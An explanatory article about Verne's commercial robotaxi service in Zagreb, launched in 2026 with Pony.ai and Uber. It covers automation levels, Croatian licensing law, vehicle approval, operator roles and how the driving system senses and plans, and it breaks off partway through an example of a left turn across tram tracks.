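# Verne's commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb

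## What began in Zagreb in April 2026

Verne, a Croatian company, began selling robotaxi rides to the public in Zagreb, the country's capital, on 8 April 2026. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers on request while an automated system drives. Verne called its service Europe's first commercial one, a claim that depends on what counts as a commercial robotaxi service. Every car had a trained person in the driver's seat, ready to take control, and this was still the case on every paid ride in early December 2026.

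Passengers booked a car through Verne's app and paid for the ride. The Chinese company Pony.ai, whose technology drives the cars, announced in *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026) that they ran every day from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. They covered about 90 square kilometres, including the wider city centre and the airport. The cars were Arcfox Alpha T5s, a Chinese electric model that Verne is using while it prepares its own two-seat car.

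The companies were open about having an operator in the front seat. In its launch statement, which appears in Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026), Verne said that trained operators would ride along "during the early phase of the rollout". It wanted to remove them as soon as regulators agreed and the service met the required standards of safety and reliability, but it gave no date. Matanović (2026) wrote in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom*, in the Croatian daily Jutarnji list, that the law had also required an operator on the commercial rides. One of the conditions for paid rides without an operator was a change to the city's traffic rules, which tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026) still described as a proposal on 3 December.

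### Who does what

Three companies share the work, on terms they announced on 26 March 2026 in *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxi Service*. Pony.ai, founded in 2016 and listed in New York and Hong Kong, supplies the seventh generation of its automated driving system for the Zagreb cars. It was already running paid robotaxis in Chinese cities. Pony.ai shares what it has learned about operating such cars with its partner, which does the local work. It calls this arrangement joint deployment and hopes to repeat it elsewhere.

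Verne owns the cars and runs the service from day to day. It is also responsible for getting approval from European regulators and decides how to divide the cars between its own app and Uber's.

Uber brings customers to the service, but its app did not carry the rides until 19 August. For the first four months, customers could buy them only through Verne's app. Uber customers request an UberX or a Comfort, two of Uber's ordinary categories, rather than a robotaxi specifically. If one of Verne's cars is free, the app may offer it to them, with instructions for starting and ending the ride. Mehraj (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe*, that these cars also had a "licensed operator" on board. Uber has sold its own self-driving unit. According to The Next Web's *Uber’s first European AV rides go live in Zagreb*, it now wants to connect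 passengers with other companies' robotaxis through its app and take a cut of each ride.

Uber is also investing in Verne or plans to. The March announcement states only that Uber "intends to invest" and gives no amount. Two weeks later, The Next Web's *Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026) described Uber as already investing, also without giving an amount.

Croatia's robotaxi contains little Croatian driving technology, because the car and its driving system both come from China. Verne adds a fleet, local operations and a relationship with the authorities. That relationship may be the hardest part for an outsider to copy. The Next Web attributes the choice of Zagreb, a city of under a million people, partly to Verne's years of talks with local regulators and its ties with one of Croatia's best-known companies.

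### Where Verne came from

That company is Rimac, an electric sports car maker based just outside Zagreb. Its founder, Mate Rimac, set up the robotaxi business with two colleagues: Marko Pejković, now Verne's chief executive, and Adriano Mudri, who designed Rimac's Nevera hypercar. Verne dates its work on self-driving taxis to 2019. For most of the time since, the business was called Project 3 Mobility, or P3. It introduced the name Verne, after the novelist Jules Verne, at a presentation on 26 June 2024, which Mobileye (2024), then the intended supplier of the driving system, reported on its website. Sources describe the tie to Rimac differently. EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *European Commission approves €179.5 million state aid to robo-taxi project* (2023) calls Project 3 Mobility a sister company of the carmaker Rimac Automobili and lists the Korean manufacturer Kia among its shareholders.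 The Next Web calls it a spin-off, while Mrazović (2026), in *Volan ostaje, vozača nema*, a news agency report from October, counts Verne as part of the Rimac Group.

The launch date slipped by two years. In March 2021 the plan was to test the whole system in 2023 and begin series production in 2024, with a fleet of 700 cars, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Rimac is developing urban mobility ecosystem with autonomous electric cars for Zagreb* (2021). Mate Rimac repeated the 2024 date at an event with Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, and added that hundreds of millions would be lost if the project failed, according to Total Croatia News' *Rimac*. In July 2023 the EU Urban Mobility Observatory still gave the end of 2024 as the earliest start of the commercial phase. By February 2024 the date had moved to 2026, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Project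 3 Mobility secures EUR 100 million for autonomous electric robotaxi* (2024). The company kept to that date at its June presentation, where it spoke of several hundred cars in Zagreb once the service began. The new car failed to move on cue at the presentation, and a man in the front row was seen to be holding a joystick, according to The Recursive's *Will European Robotaxi Dream Survive Its Own Hype?*. When Pejković said on launch day, "We said we would launch in Zagreb in 2026. Today, we did", he was right about the revised date but did not mention the original one. The launch was also less ambitious than the 2021 project, which was to have been a car without a steering wheel or pedals that could drive itself anywhere. Mrazović reports that the public should be able to ride without an operator in the car in 2027.

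### What the words mean

The coverage in April was confusing on the most important point, whether the cars ran without a human operator. bne IntelliNews' *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) reported that customers could now pay for "driverless rides", but added a few lines later that the cars would carry trained operators. Pejković spoke of "real autonomous rides", which is easier to defend, since the system was doing the driving. When Uber joined in August, Matanović (2026), in *Zagrepčani od večeras kao prvi u Europi mogu naručiti autonomno taksi vozilo*, warned readers that "without a driver" needed qualification, because a licensed operator still sat at the wheel.

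Engineers use stricter terms, most of which come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. Its publisher, SAE International, is an association that writes technical standards for vehicles. J3016 lists "autonomous", "self-driving" and "robotic" as deprecated terms, though people still use them.

In this vocabulary, an automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving continuously within a defined set of conditions. Driving here includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not deciding where to go. A system that steers and holds its speed but needs a person to watch the road does not meet the definition.

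The conditions can include weather, time of day and type of road. The condition customers notice first is the operating area, meaning the streets where the cars have approval to drive themselves or where their makers have set them up to do so. A robotaxi company can limit bookings to trips between points its cars can reach, so a passenger may never see the car reach the edge of its area.

A safety operator is the trained person in the driver's seat who watches the system and can take control. The companies also use terms such as "trained autonomous vehicle operator" and "licensed operator". A driverless ride is one with no safety operator in the car, even if people watch it from a control room. SAE International similarly defines "driverless operation" as covering a car that is empty, or whose occupants are neither driving nor standing by to take over, regardless of any remote staff. By this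 definition, Verne had sold no driverless rides by early December 2026.

### One trip at three levels

SAE International grades driving automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are relevant to Zagreb. The levels describe how duties are divided between person and machine, which is clearest when something breaks. They don't measure how well a car drives.

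Suppose a passenger is travelling from the centre of Zagreb to the airport, and halfway there a radar sensor fails, so the system can no longer reliably detect what is in front of the car.

In a level 2 car, a person is still driving even while the car steers itself and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead. The driver has to watch the road throughout, notice when something is wrong and act at once, and cannot count on a warning that leaves time to think. In one of the standard's examples, which involves a simpler system that only steers, a camera fails and the message appears on the display just as the steering function switches off.

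At level 3 the system does all the driving. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must be ready to take over. If the radar fails, the system alerts her to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds, perhaps more slowly. She can then drive on to the airport herself, or stop if she thinks the car is unfit to continue. Some level 3 cars can pull over by themselves in easy places, such as a clear hard shoulder, but their designers do not guarantee this everywhere. If she has fallen asleep and does not respond, the car may have a last resort, such as braking to a halt in its lane.

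A level 4 system must handle problems without the passenger's help. When the trip should not go on, it must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which means bringing the car to a safe stop. In the standard's example of a car working in a city centre, the system switches on the hazard lights, steers to the side of the road, parks and calls for help. A more serious fault might leave it able only to stop where it is, which on an airport road is worse than parking at the side. The same duty applies if the car is about to leave its operating area. The makers may allow a person to take over instead, but the system must be able to stop safely even if nobody does.

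In 2021 the project promised level 5 autonomy, which would have no limits on where and when the system can drive. The Recursive describes how the project "quietly" moved from level 5 to level 4. The change matters less for a taxi service in one city, because its cars don't need to drive anywhere else.

A level 4 car with a safety operator is still a level 4 car, because SAE International assigns levels by the roles the designers intended, not by what people do on a particular day. A driver who stops paying attention while using cruise control is still the driver, and by the same logic an operator with her hands near the wheel does not turn a level 4 system into a level 2 one. Verne and Pony.ai intend their system to work with nobody in the driver's seat, and they began testing it that way in September, so it has to be a level 4 design.

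The level describes the system's design, but passengers in April 2026 also had an operator who could brake if the system missed something. A smooth ride to the airport therefore did not show them how the system would have managed alone.

The main dates so far are these:

- 8 April 2026: Verne starts selling rides in its own app, with a safety operator in every car.
- 19 August 2026: Uber starts offering the rides in its app, also with a safety operator.
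- 10 September 2026: Verne and Pony.ai start driverless tests, which customers cannot book.
- 3 December 2026: Croatian media report a proposed city rule that would help clear the way for paid driverless rides.

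## Getting permission to carry passengers

Croatia has had a legal route to a driverless taxi service since the end of 2024, when parliament passed amendments to two laws (Official Gazette 136/2024 and 145/2024). A company that wants to sell driverless rides must satisfy both the Road Transport Act, which governs the business of carrying people and goods, and the Road Traffic Safety Act, which governs conduct on the road, including who may drive and who pays fines.

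Neither law sets out the steps as a sequence, but most of them depend on an earlier one, so in practice the order is roughly this:

1. The car gets its technical approval, and the company registers it in Croatia.
2. The company's operators qualify under a special training programme.
3. The city decides where fully automated vehicles may drive, then approves their use for the service.
4. The transport ministry tries the service out in real traffic, using one of the registered cars, and writes a report.
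5. The ministry issues a licence that names the area in which the company may carry passengers.

In early December 2026 Zagreb was still working on the third step.

### What the law counts as a robotaxi service

The Road Transport Act has a separate category for this business, automated passenger transport. IUS-INFO's legal database text, *Zakon o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu* (2018), gives the definition as it stood on 19 December 2024, before the 2026 taxi bill. Under this definition, a company registered in Croatia carries one passenger, or a group travelling together, in a fully automated vehicle within a predefined area. The passenger places one order through an app and makes one payment, and the app must show the maximum price and the planned route in advance. Parliament took the definition almost word for word from the government's final bill, Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Konačni prijedlog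 zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu* (2024).

Much of this would also apply to an ordinary Uber ride. But people can order a taxi by phone or directly from the driver, and a taximeter can set the fare, while a robotaxi company may take orders only through an app. The Act does, however, let a robotaxi drop passengers off at several places, while a taxi must drop its whole group off at one.

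The two businesses also deal with different authorities. A taxi firm, which can be one self-employed person, gets its licence from the county or from Zagreb's administration, then a permit from each town where it wants to pick people up. The town cannot limit the number of permits and has 15 days to decide on an application, after which the transport ministry takes over. A robotaxi operator must be a company or other legal entity. It gets its licence from the ministry but needs the city's approval first, and the article requiring that approval sets no deadline for the city. On paper, a city could therefore delay a robotaxi operator far more easily than a taxi firm.

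### Approving the car

In the European Union, a new car normally needs type approval. Once the authority of one member state has approved a model, the manufacturer can sell it throughout the Union, with a certificate for each car confirming that it matches the approved model. Most of the technical rules for type approval assume a driver, but Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, sets out how an authority approves the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle. The manufacturer has to document how the system drives, where it may operate and what it does when something fails. The authority checks the documents, audits how the manufacturer manages safety, and has the vehicle tested.

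A companion regulation, 2022/2236, limited numbers from the start. It set technical requirements for fully automated vehicles "produced in small series", which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 of one type a year across the EU. It is unclear whether that cap still applies in late 2026. It would hardly affect a service in Zagreb alone, since even the 2021 plan was for 700 cars, but it would matter to a company hoping to put the same model into many European cities.

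Croatia's own rules on approval are in the Road Traffic Safety Act. Under the government's final bill to amend it, *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa* (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, 14 November 2024), a manufacturer can show that a vehicle meets the requirements with a certificate of conformity or a national approval for that individual vehicle. The version parliament adopted may differ in places. Individual approval could suit a company starting with a few cars, but it would be a slow way to build a fleet of hundreds. There is still no legal way to put Verne's own two-seat car on the road.

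The car also has to meet Croatian technical rules. The transport ministry published a draft for consultation in 2024, in e-Savjetovanja's *Pravilnik o izmjenama i dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim uvjetima vozila*, but the final version may differ. The draft requires a secure data link that lets a remote operator watch the car. If the link fails for more than 60 seconds, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, so a long gap in mobile coverage would end a trip even if the car were driving well. The car must also tell passengers what it is doing and let the remote operator speak to them.

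The draft also requires the car to recognise officials and follow their instructions, for example when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. This rule is probably harder to meet. The company has to prove that the car can do this when it applies for its licence, but the draft gives no test for it. The car must also protect its passengers and other road users equally, and the draft doesn't explain how an engineer would show that it does.

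*Pravilnik o dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim pregledima vozila na cesti* (Ministarstvo unutarnjih poslova, 2025), a rulebook that the interior ministry adopted in January 2025, covers roadside inspections of self-driving cars. The operator, in the car or remotely, moves it as the inspector directs and must be able to work every device being inspected. Loose or missing sensors count as defects, as does a software identification number that doesn't match the manufacturer's records. Checking the number should expose a car running a version its maker has not declared. If nobody can control the car manually, the inspection cannot go ahead, which also counts as a defect. The rulebook doesn't require a steering wheel, but a car without one would need some other means of manual control.

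### Operators who do not drive

Croatian law takes its two operator roles from Regulation 2022/1426. Under the Croatian government's bill, the on-board operator, who sits in the car, can switch the automated driving system on or off, restart it, or order it to carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. While the car is stationary, the operator can confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes. If the car has stopped after a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the operator can have it drive to a suitable place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The operator may also change the route or the stops, and help passengers in an emergency.

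The remote intervention operator does the same things from outside the car, if it is safe to do them from there. In both cases the system drives throughout.

Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street, and a robotaxi stops behind it and proposes going round. A remote operator checks the camera images and approves the move, and the system steers the car past the van. If she drove the car herself, using a wheel and pedals in the control room, she would be outside the legal definition of her job.

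Although neither operator drives, the bill requires both to hold a driving licence and a certificate from the special training programme. They must be in Croatia while working, so Pony.ai could not use staff in China as operators.

The Road Transport Act does not require a person in the car. In IUS-INFO's text of the Act, the company must have a remote intervention operator and "enough" operators of either kind for the number of cars on the road. The Act leaves the number to a rulebook from the transport minister. That number will determine much of the cost of a driverless service, because a company that needs one remote operator for every car still has to pay one person per car.

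### The licence

Article 51.a of the Road Transport Act lists ten conditions for the licence. Several are usual for a transport business, such as a clean record, a qualified transport manager, a base in Croatia and no unpaid taxes or social contributions. To meet the financial condition, a robotaxi company, like a taxi firm, only has to insure its passengers. Ordinary passenger carriers using cars have to show assets of €3,000 for the first vehicle and €1,500 for each further one.

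An ordinary carrier can use a leased vehicle, but a robotaxi company must own at least one registered vehicle for the service. Verne meets this requirement because it owns the Zagreb cars.

The remaining conditions are specific to driverless cars. The company must have enough operators, proof that the vehicle meets the technical rules, the city's approval and a favourable report from the transport ministry. For the report, the ministry tests the passenger service in real conditions on a registered sample vehicle. This test is separate from type approval, and a car with a valid EU certificate could still do badly at picking up passengers beside a tram stop in Zagreb, for example. The Act leaves the content of the test to the same ministerial rulebook that sets the number of operators, so the Act alone does not show how demanding the test is.

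A company whose application is rejected cannot appeal, but it can go to the administrative court. A licensed company may pick up and drop off passengers only in the area named in its licence. It may also use bus lanes, and stop at bus stops and taxi ranks to let passengers in and out. Ordinary licences last ten years, and the Act's general rules on issuing and revoking them also apply to this type of licence. Under those rules, the authority must revoke a licence when the holder stops meeting any condition for it. These conditions seem to include the city's approval, which would give Zagreb some control over the service even after the ministry had licensed it.

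### Who answers for the car

The Croatian government's bill makes the owner of a fully automated vehicle, rather than a driver, responsible for traffic offences such as running a red light. In Zagreb, that owner is Verne. The owner pays the fine that a person would have paid for the same offence, plus €230. It is not liable if someone interfered with the car without authority, or if another person was at fault and the owner identifies that person and explains what they did.

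This rule covers traffic offences. According to the memorandum attached to the bill, the bill would also settle responsibility for accidents. But the new articles do not specify who compensates an injured cyclist, or how the owner and the maker of the driving system would share the cost, so other laws would have to cover this.

Investigators will depend heavily on the car's recorded data, since there may be no driver to question. The owner must store driving data whenever an operator intervenes, the car makes a safe stop, the car changes lane or turns unexpectedly, or a crash or other dangerous incident occurs. The owner must keep the data for 30 days, or until proceedings end if the data are evidence in a case. The interior ministry and other supervisory bodies can demand the data.

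Cameras must film the car's journey in real time, but the owner keeps a recording only when the car's event data recorder is triggered, and then for 90 days. The owner would keep no footage of a near miss too mild to trigger the recorder. A pedestrian who wanted to complain about one could rely on the driving data at best, and perhaps only for a month.

The bill backs these duties with fines:

| Breach | Who pays | Fine |
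|---|---|---|
| Driving outside the approved area | Owner | €10,000–132,000, and temporary loss of the car if repeated |
| Failing to mark the car as fully automated | Owner | €5,000–15,000 |
| Letting an unqualified or unfit operator work | Owner | €5,000–15,000 |
| Working as an operator while unqualified or unfit | Operator | €1,000–5,000 |
| Withholding, failing to record or misusing data or video | Owner | €10,000–50,000 |
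| Failing to keep driving data for 30 days | Owner | €50,000–132,000 |
| Failing to keep stored video for 90 days | Owner | €132,000 |
| Deliberately obstructing a fully automated vehicle | Other road user | €1,000–5,000 |

A company would be fined far more for losing a video than for putting an unqualified person in charge of its cars. That makes sense if the government's main worry was that a company might erase evidence against itself. The last row makes sense because if a robotaxi always stops for people, some might step in front of it for fun to make it brake.

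The interior ministry's strongest power is to ban an entire type of vehicle from the roads. It must do so if a fully automated vehicle is involved in an incident that seriously endangers safety and no operator had intervened. The ban lasts until the fault is fixed, and the owner can challenge it in court but cannot appeal. Verne launched with a single model, so one such incident could take its whole fleet off the road. However, if a remote operator had confirmed the manoeuvre that led to the incident, Verne could argue that an operator had intervened and that the ministry had no power to impose the ban.

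### Zagreb's new traffic rule

Croatian cities regulate traffic on their own streets under Article 5 of the Road Traffic Safety Act. In Zagreb, the City Assembly does this through a general traffic decision, according to Grad Zagreb's explanation of an earlier amendment, *Obrazloženje Prijedloga odluke o izmjenama i dopunama Odluke o uređenju prometa*. The 2024 bill added a fifteenth item to the list of matters a city may regulate: the area where fully automated vehicles may drive. Grad Zagreb's *Odluka o izmjenama i dopunama Odluke o uređenju prometa* (2024) had just added a fourteenth item to Zagreb's own list, on vehicles entering the protected historic centre, and did not mention automated vehicles.

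Varaždin, a much smaller city in the north, acted before Zagreb. In June 2025, Grad Varaždin (2025) included the fifteenth item in a draft traffic decision, using the same words as the bill. Zagreb's proposal became public in December 2026, nearly two years after the change in the law and almost three months after the first driverless tests on its streets.

The city would add one item and one article to its decision. As tportal quotes it, the new article would allow fully automated vehicles on the public roads and other surfaces the decision covers, wherever "motor vehicle traffic is permitted". The amendment does not list specific streets, corridors or districts, or cap the number of vehicles. It would apply to every carrier, including Verne's competitors. Pedestrian zones would presumably stay closed to robotaxis, as they are to other cars.

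This is about as permissive as a city can be, but it would not by itself put driverless cars on every street. The ministry's licence has to name an area, which could be much smaller than the city, and the driving system has its own limits. Zagreb would in effect leave the choice of streets to the ministry and the company, and give up the chance to open them one district at a time. If the cars caused trouble in one neighbourhood, the city would have to change its rule again or reconsider its approval.

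The proposal also gives no start date for paid driverless rides, because further steps have to follow it. Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!* reports the city's explanation that the Road Transport Act requires the city to approve such traffic in its area, and that it must settle how the vehicles may use its streets before it can do so.

On 3 December, Zagreb's plan was still a proposal that the City Assembly would have to adopt. The interior ministry would probably have to consent too, since the City of Varaždin's draft makes that city's traffic rules subject to the ministry's prior consent. No objections were apparent at that point.

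### The legal basis for the rides so far

By then, Verne had been selling rides for almost eight months. If the city must set its rule before it can approve a robotaxi service, the ministry could not have licensed one during those months, and the paid rides must have had some other legal basis, though it is unclear what.

Legally, the rides were most likely ordinary taxi rides. The safety operator can take the wheel, so she could count as the driver. She would then need a taxi driver's card, for which the Road Transport Act requires a driving licence, a theory exam, a clean record and a minimum age of 21. The company would need a taxi licence and a permit from Zagreb. In April, Matanović reported that the law required an operator, which fits this reading because an ordinary taxi always has a driver.

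The term "licensed operator", which Net.hr's *Revolucija na zagrebačkim ulicama* (2026) also used when Uber joined, doesn't specify which licence the operator holds. It could be a taxi driver's card or the certificate for operators of fully automated vehicles. But the on-board operator under the new law does not drive, so that role doesn't match a job that includes taking the wheel.

The bill from Vlada Republike Hrvatske defines vehicles in a way that complicates the taxi explanation. It calls a vehicle "fully automated" if it was designed and built to move without any supervision by a driver, and "automated" if it drives itself for a time but still expects or needs a driver to intervene. If the law classes Verne's cars by their level 4 design, they are fully automated even with a safety operator at the wheel, and they needed an approved area from the first day. If it classes them by how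 the company uses them on a given trip, a car with a driver on hand is only automated, and the taxi rules are enough. The authorities let the service run, which suggests that they took the second view or had given some approval that did not become public.

*Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (Avto magazin, 2026) reports that by the September tests the driver's seat was empty and only invited passengers rode. According to the bill's memorandum, Croatian law already required a driver to sit in the driver's seat and drive, except in a fully automated vehicle. Verne must have relied on that exception, so its cars had to be fully automated vehicles in September, even if they may have been ordinary taxis in August.

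Verne may not have needed a passenger licence for these drives. The Road Transport Act defines public transport as a for-profit service open to all users on the same terms, and a ride for invited guests is not open to all. Verne still needed permission to put the cars on the road, and the bill is inconsistent about this. According to the memorandum, companies may test in an area approved by whoever manages the road, and need the transport ministry's consent to go outside it. The articles contain no such rule for tests. They mention only the area set under the city's powers and the ministry's approval for driving outside it, and they add prototype testing to an existing article without giving conditions.

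The legal basis of Verne's tests remains unclear. Verne could have used any of these routes, or the drives could have been part of the ministry's own test for the licence. With no city rule in place, permission from the road manager or the ministry looks more likely than permission based on an area set by the city.

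## Choosing the car and preparing it for Zagreb

Verne designed its own two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, but launched the Zagreb service with another company's car, the Arcfox Alpha T5. The T5 is a Chinese electric SUV that still has everything a human driver needs.

Because of that difference, Verne could either launch with the Arcfox in April 2026 or wait for its own car and for the rules to change. A car without controls can't work as a taxi until its driving system can operate without a safety operator and the authorities allow it to, because nobody on board could take over. A car with a steering wheel can carry paying passengers before then, with an operator to correct its mistakes while the companies learn about the city.

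### The two-seater

Verne presented the two-seater in June 2024. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that the car has two seats because most taxi rides carry only one or two people, so a larger car would have empty seats on most trips. A family of three, however, would have to book two cars. According to The Next Web's *Uber, Pony.ai, and Rimac's Verne announce Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026), the car's creators compare its legroom to that in the back of a Rolls-Royce. They also wanted rides to be cheaper than those with Uber or its rival Bolt.

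The Israeli company Mobileye was going to supply the driving system. The Next Web reports that Verne switched to Pony.ai before the launch, but gives no reason. Pony.ai probably appealed to Verne partly because it could provide a complete robotaxi, with its sensors and software already fitted to a car in production, while Verne's own car was still a prototype.

Verne planned to build the two-seater in Lučko, near Zagreb. Construction of the factory began in February 2025 on a 28,500-square-metre site, with up to 400 jobs planned and production due to start in 2026. In March 2026 The Next Web described the car as still in prototype testing. On launch day Juurikas (2026), in *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis*, called the car "still the end goal". By October it still had no date. Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told Mrazović that the company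 was working on it continuously and wanted it on the road at some point. He said one obstacle was that the necessary regulations did not exist yet, but he did not specify which rules were missing. It is unclear whether the factory has made any cars.

Even with new rules, Verne might struggle to keep the factory busy. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, reported in September that the EU's cap of 1,500 fully automated cars a year still applied. Above that number, Verne would have to seek permission from each country. The company intended the factory to supply cities around the world, and it may need customers outside the EU sooner than it expected.

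Verne does not plan to write its own driving software either, because Cindrić expects all driving systems to be more or less the same in the foreseeable future. Verne will work instead on what passengers can do during the ride, such as watching films.

If Cindrić is right, Verne has avoided years of expensive work on something it can buy, and it can choose the cheapest supplier. It has already changed supplier once, before the service opened. Replacing Pony.ai now would mean fitting different sensors and computers, mapping the city again and probably repeating much of the approval process, so even systems that drive equally well could be hard to swap. The argument also suits Verne, which has no driving system of its own.

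### The Arcfox Alpha T5

The Chinese carmaker BAIC makes the Alpha T5 under its Arcfox brand. It is one of three models that Pony.ai showed with the seventh generation of its driving system, according to China Daily's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025). Pony.ai developed the other two with Toyota and with GAC, another Chinese carmaker. Pony.ai says the system is designed to last 10 years or 600,000 kilometres, an average of 60,000 kilometres a year, which is far more than most private cars cover.

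A taxi earns nothing while it charges, so charging speed matters more to its operator than to a private owner. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that the car's 800-volt electrical system lets it add more than 250 kilometres of range in about ten minutes at a suitable fast charger.

EVwire, an electric vehicle news site, reported that the cars in the driverless tests have a modified interior and that the tests run under Croatian rules for prototypes. When Mrazović tried one of the cars in October, Verne had removed the front passenger seat to make more room for passengers and added a large screen that shows the whole route and offers entertainment. The car does not set off until the passengers have closed all the doors and fastened their seat belts. Its top speed is 130 km/h, but the companies currently limit it to 80 km/h.

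The car still has a steering wheel and pedals. Cindrić said that, for now, it has to have them and the other equipment a driver needs. The safety operator also needs them on paid rides, and someone has to be able to control the car manually during a Croatian roadside inspection.

### From sensors to steering

The following description of the driving system, including the figures, comes from Pony.ai. It applies to the seventh generation in general, so the Zagreb cars may differ in detail.

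The system starts with six types of sensor, all of them mass-produced, according to *Pony.ai Accelerates Gen-7 Robotaxi Deployment with Road Testing Launch in China's Guangdong*, a company announcement from June 2025. Pony.ai gives these numbers for each car:

| Sensor | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 9 | Measures distances with laser beams and builds a three-dimensional picture, by day or night |
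| Camera | 14 | Covers all directions and picks up colours and writing, such as traffic lights and signs |
| Radar | 4 | Measures distance and speed with radio waves, and copes best with rain, snow and fog |
| Microphone | 4 | Picks up sounds, presumably including sirens |
| Wade sensor | 2 | Detects water on the road |
| Collision sensor set | 1 | Detects an impact |

The sensors overlap because each type has weaknesses. A camera can distinguish a red light from a green one but may work poorly when facing a low sun. Lidar can measure the distance to a pedestrian in the dark but cannot detect a traffic light's colour.

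According to Pony.ai, the sensors can detect objects up to 650 metres away, a distance the car would cover in 29 seconds at 80 km/h. In central Zagreb, buildings, vans and trams would usually block the view much sooner, so the long range is more useful on the road to the airport.

The sensor data go to a computer in the car. Pony.ai designed it around four NVIDIA chips, according to *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*. It runs the DriveOS operating system, which *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026) describes as safety-certified. The computer has to work in real time because a car in traffic cannot wait for a distant data centre to reply.

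To use its map, the system has to find the car's position on it. Satellite positioning can be several metres out between tall buildings, which is enough to put the car in the wrong lane. An inertial unit measures how the car accelerates and turns, so the system can track its movement when the satellite signal is poor. Pony.ai combines these measurements with a detailed map. Systems of this kind usually also compare nearby features, such as kerbs and poles, with the map.

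The software then identifies what is around the car, such as a cyclist, a tram or a plastic bag in the wind. It mostly relies on models that have learned from large amounts of data, but Pony.ai adds some simple rules. One is that pedestrians don't usually move faster than 10 metres per second (36 km/h), which is close to the speed of a top sprinter. If a model labels something faster as a pedestrian, the label is probably wrong, and the object may be someone on a scooter.

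For each road user, the software predicts several possible paths and gives each a probability. The planning software uses these predictions to choose the car's route, lane and speed. It calculates the best move under each prediction and prepares for the worst case. It also uses game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others do. For example, if the robotaxi edges forward at a junction, another driver may slow down to let it in or speed up to get through first.

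Pony.ai also calls its technology "end-to-end", which usually means that one model learns to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. That seems to conflict with having separate steps for recognition, prediction and planning. The company says it combines the end-to-end approach with the strengths of separate modules, so the steps may be less distinct in the software than they appear in this description.

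### When something breaks

A driverless car needs backups because nobody in it can take over. Pony.ai duplicates the sensors, computers, power supply and actuators (the parts that steer and brake the car). Processors check one another's output, and some software can move to a different type of processor after an error. If the main power supply fails, a second one keeps the computer running.

The system has three modes, and normally drives in the one with everything available. If it detects a fault, it can switch to a degraded mode and drive the car to a safe place. For a more serious fault, a last mode should at least stop the car in its lane without a collision. The two fallback modes run on physically separate sensors and computers, so a fault in the main computer should not disable them.

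In the earlier example of a radar failing on the way to the airport, the system should be able to use the degraded mode to get the car off the road. Pony.ai designed the last mode to prevent an immediate crash, but someone would still have to get the passengers and the car out of traffic.

### Fitting the system to Zagreb

The system can drive in Shenzhen, but it still needed to be prepared for Zagreb. Cindrić told Mrazović that the companies had calibrated it for the city's traffic by mapping the streets and collecting data. He said they had included every sign, pedestrian crossing, cycle lane and tram track.

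Such a map shows things the system's sensors may miss, such as a sign hidden by a parked lorry or a tram track covered by snow. But the map goes out of date when workers close a lane or move a crossing, so the car must be able to detect such changes. The system also tracks road closures, weather and road conditions, and takes them into account when choosing a route.

The map covers only part of what is different about a new city. Ron Zheng, a senior partner at the consultancy Roland Berger, says Chinese companies have to adapt their algorithms with local data because European traffic rules, signs and mixtures of traffic differ markedly from those in China (Wang, 2026, *Chinese autonomous taxi technology enters European markets*). A map can show where a tram stop is, for instance, but the system needs examples of local behaviour to predict well how often people will run across the road to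 catch a tram.

Pony.ai does much of its training in simulation. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes PonyWorld, a system that generates traffic scenes for the driving software to practise in. The company argues that software trained only to copy people can't drive better than they do, while practice lets it find better ways to drive. Simulation also lets the software rehearse rare dangers, such as a child suddenly appearing in the road, without putting anyone at risk. Data from Zagreb's streets should remain useful, though, because the simulated people have to behave like real ones.

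Pony.ai says its tools have cut the time needed to enter a new city from six months to half a month, but it is unclear how long Zagreb took. Road tests were already under way when the three companies announced their partnership, less than two weeks before paid rides began.

The annual report presents central Zagreb, with its old town and new developments, as evidence that the system can handle complex city traffic. That evidence was weak while every car had a safety operator. When the companies began driverless tests in September, they used a single 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport, rather than the whole area used for paid rides. Evidently they wanted more preparation, or more evidence, before allowing driverless cars on a street.

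### A left turn across the tram tracks

Trams make some turns in Zagreb harder because a tram can't swerve and takes longer to stop than a car.

Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to turn left from a wide street into a side street. Two tram tracks run down the middle of the wide street, to the car's left, and a woman is waiting at a pedestrian crossing just beyond them. A tram is coming from behind, say 100 metres away, and no cars are approaching from the front.

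The map shows the tracks and the crossing, and the system locates the car relative to both. Lidar and radar measure the tram's distance and speed. The tram is moving at 10 metres per second and will arrive in 10 seconds. The cameras and lidar detect the woman, and the software identifies her as a pedestrian. It estimates a 70% chance that she will keep waiting and a 30% chance that she will step into the road.

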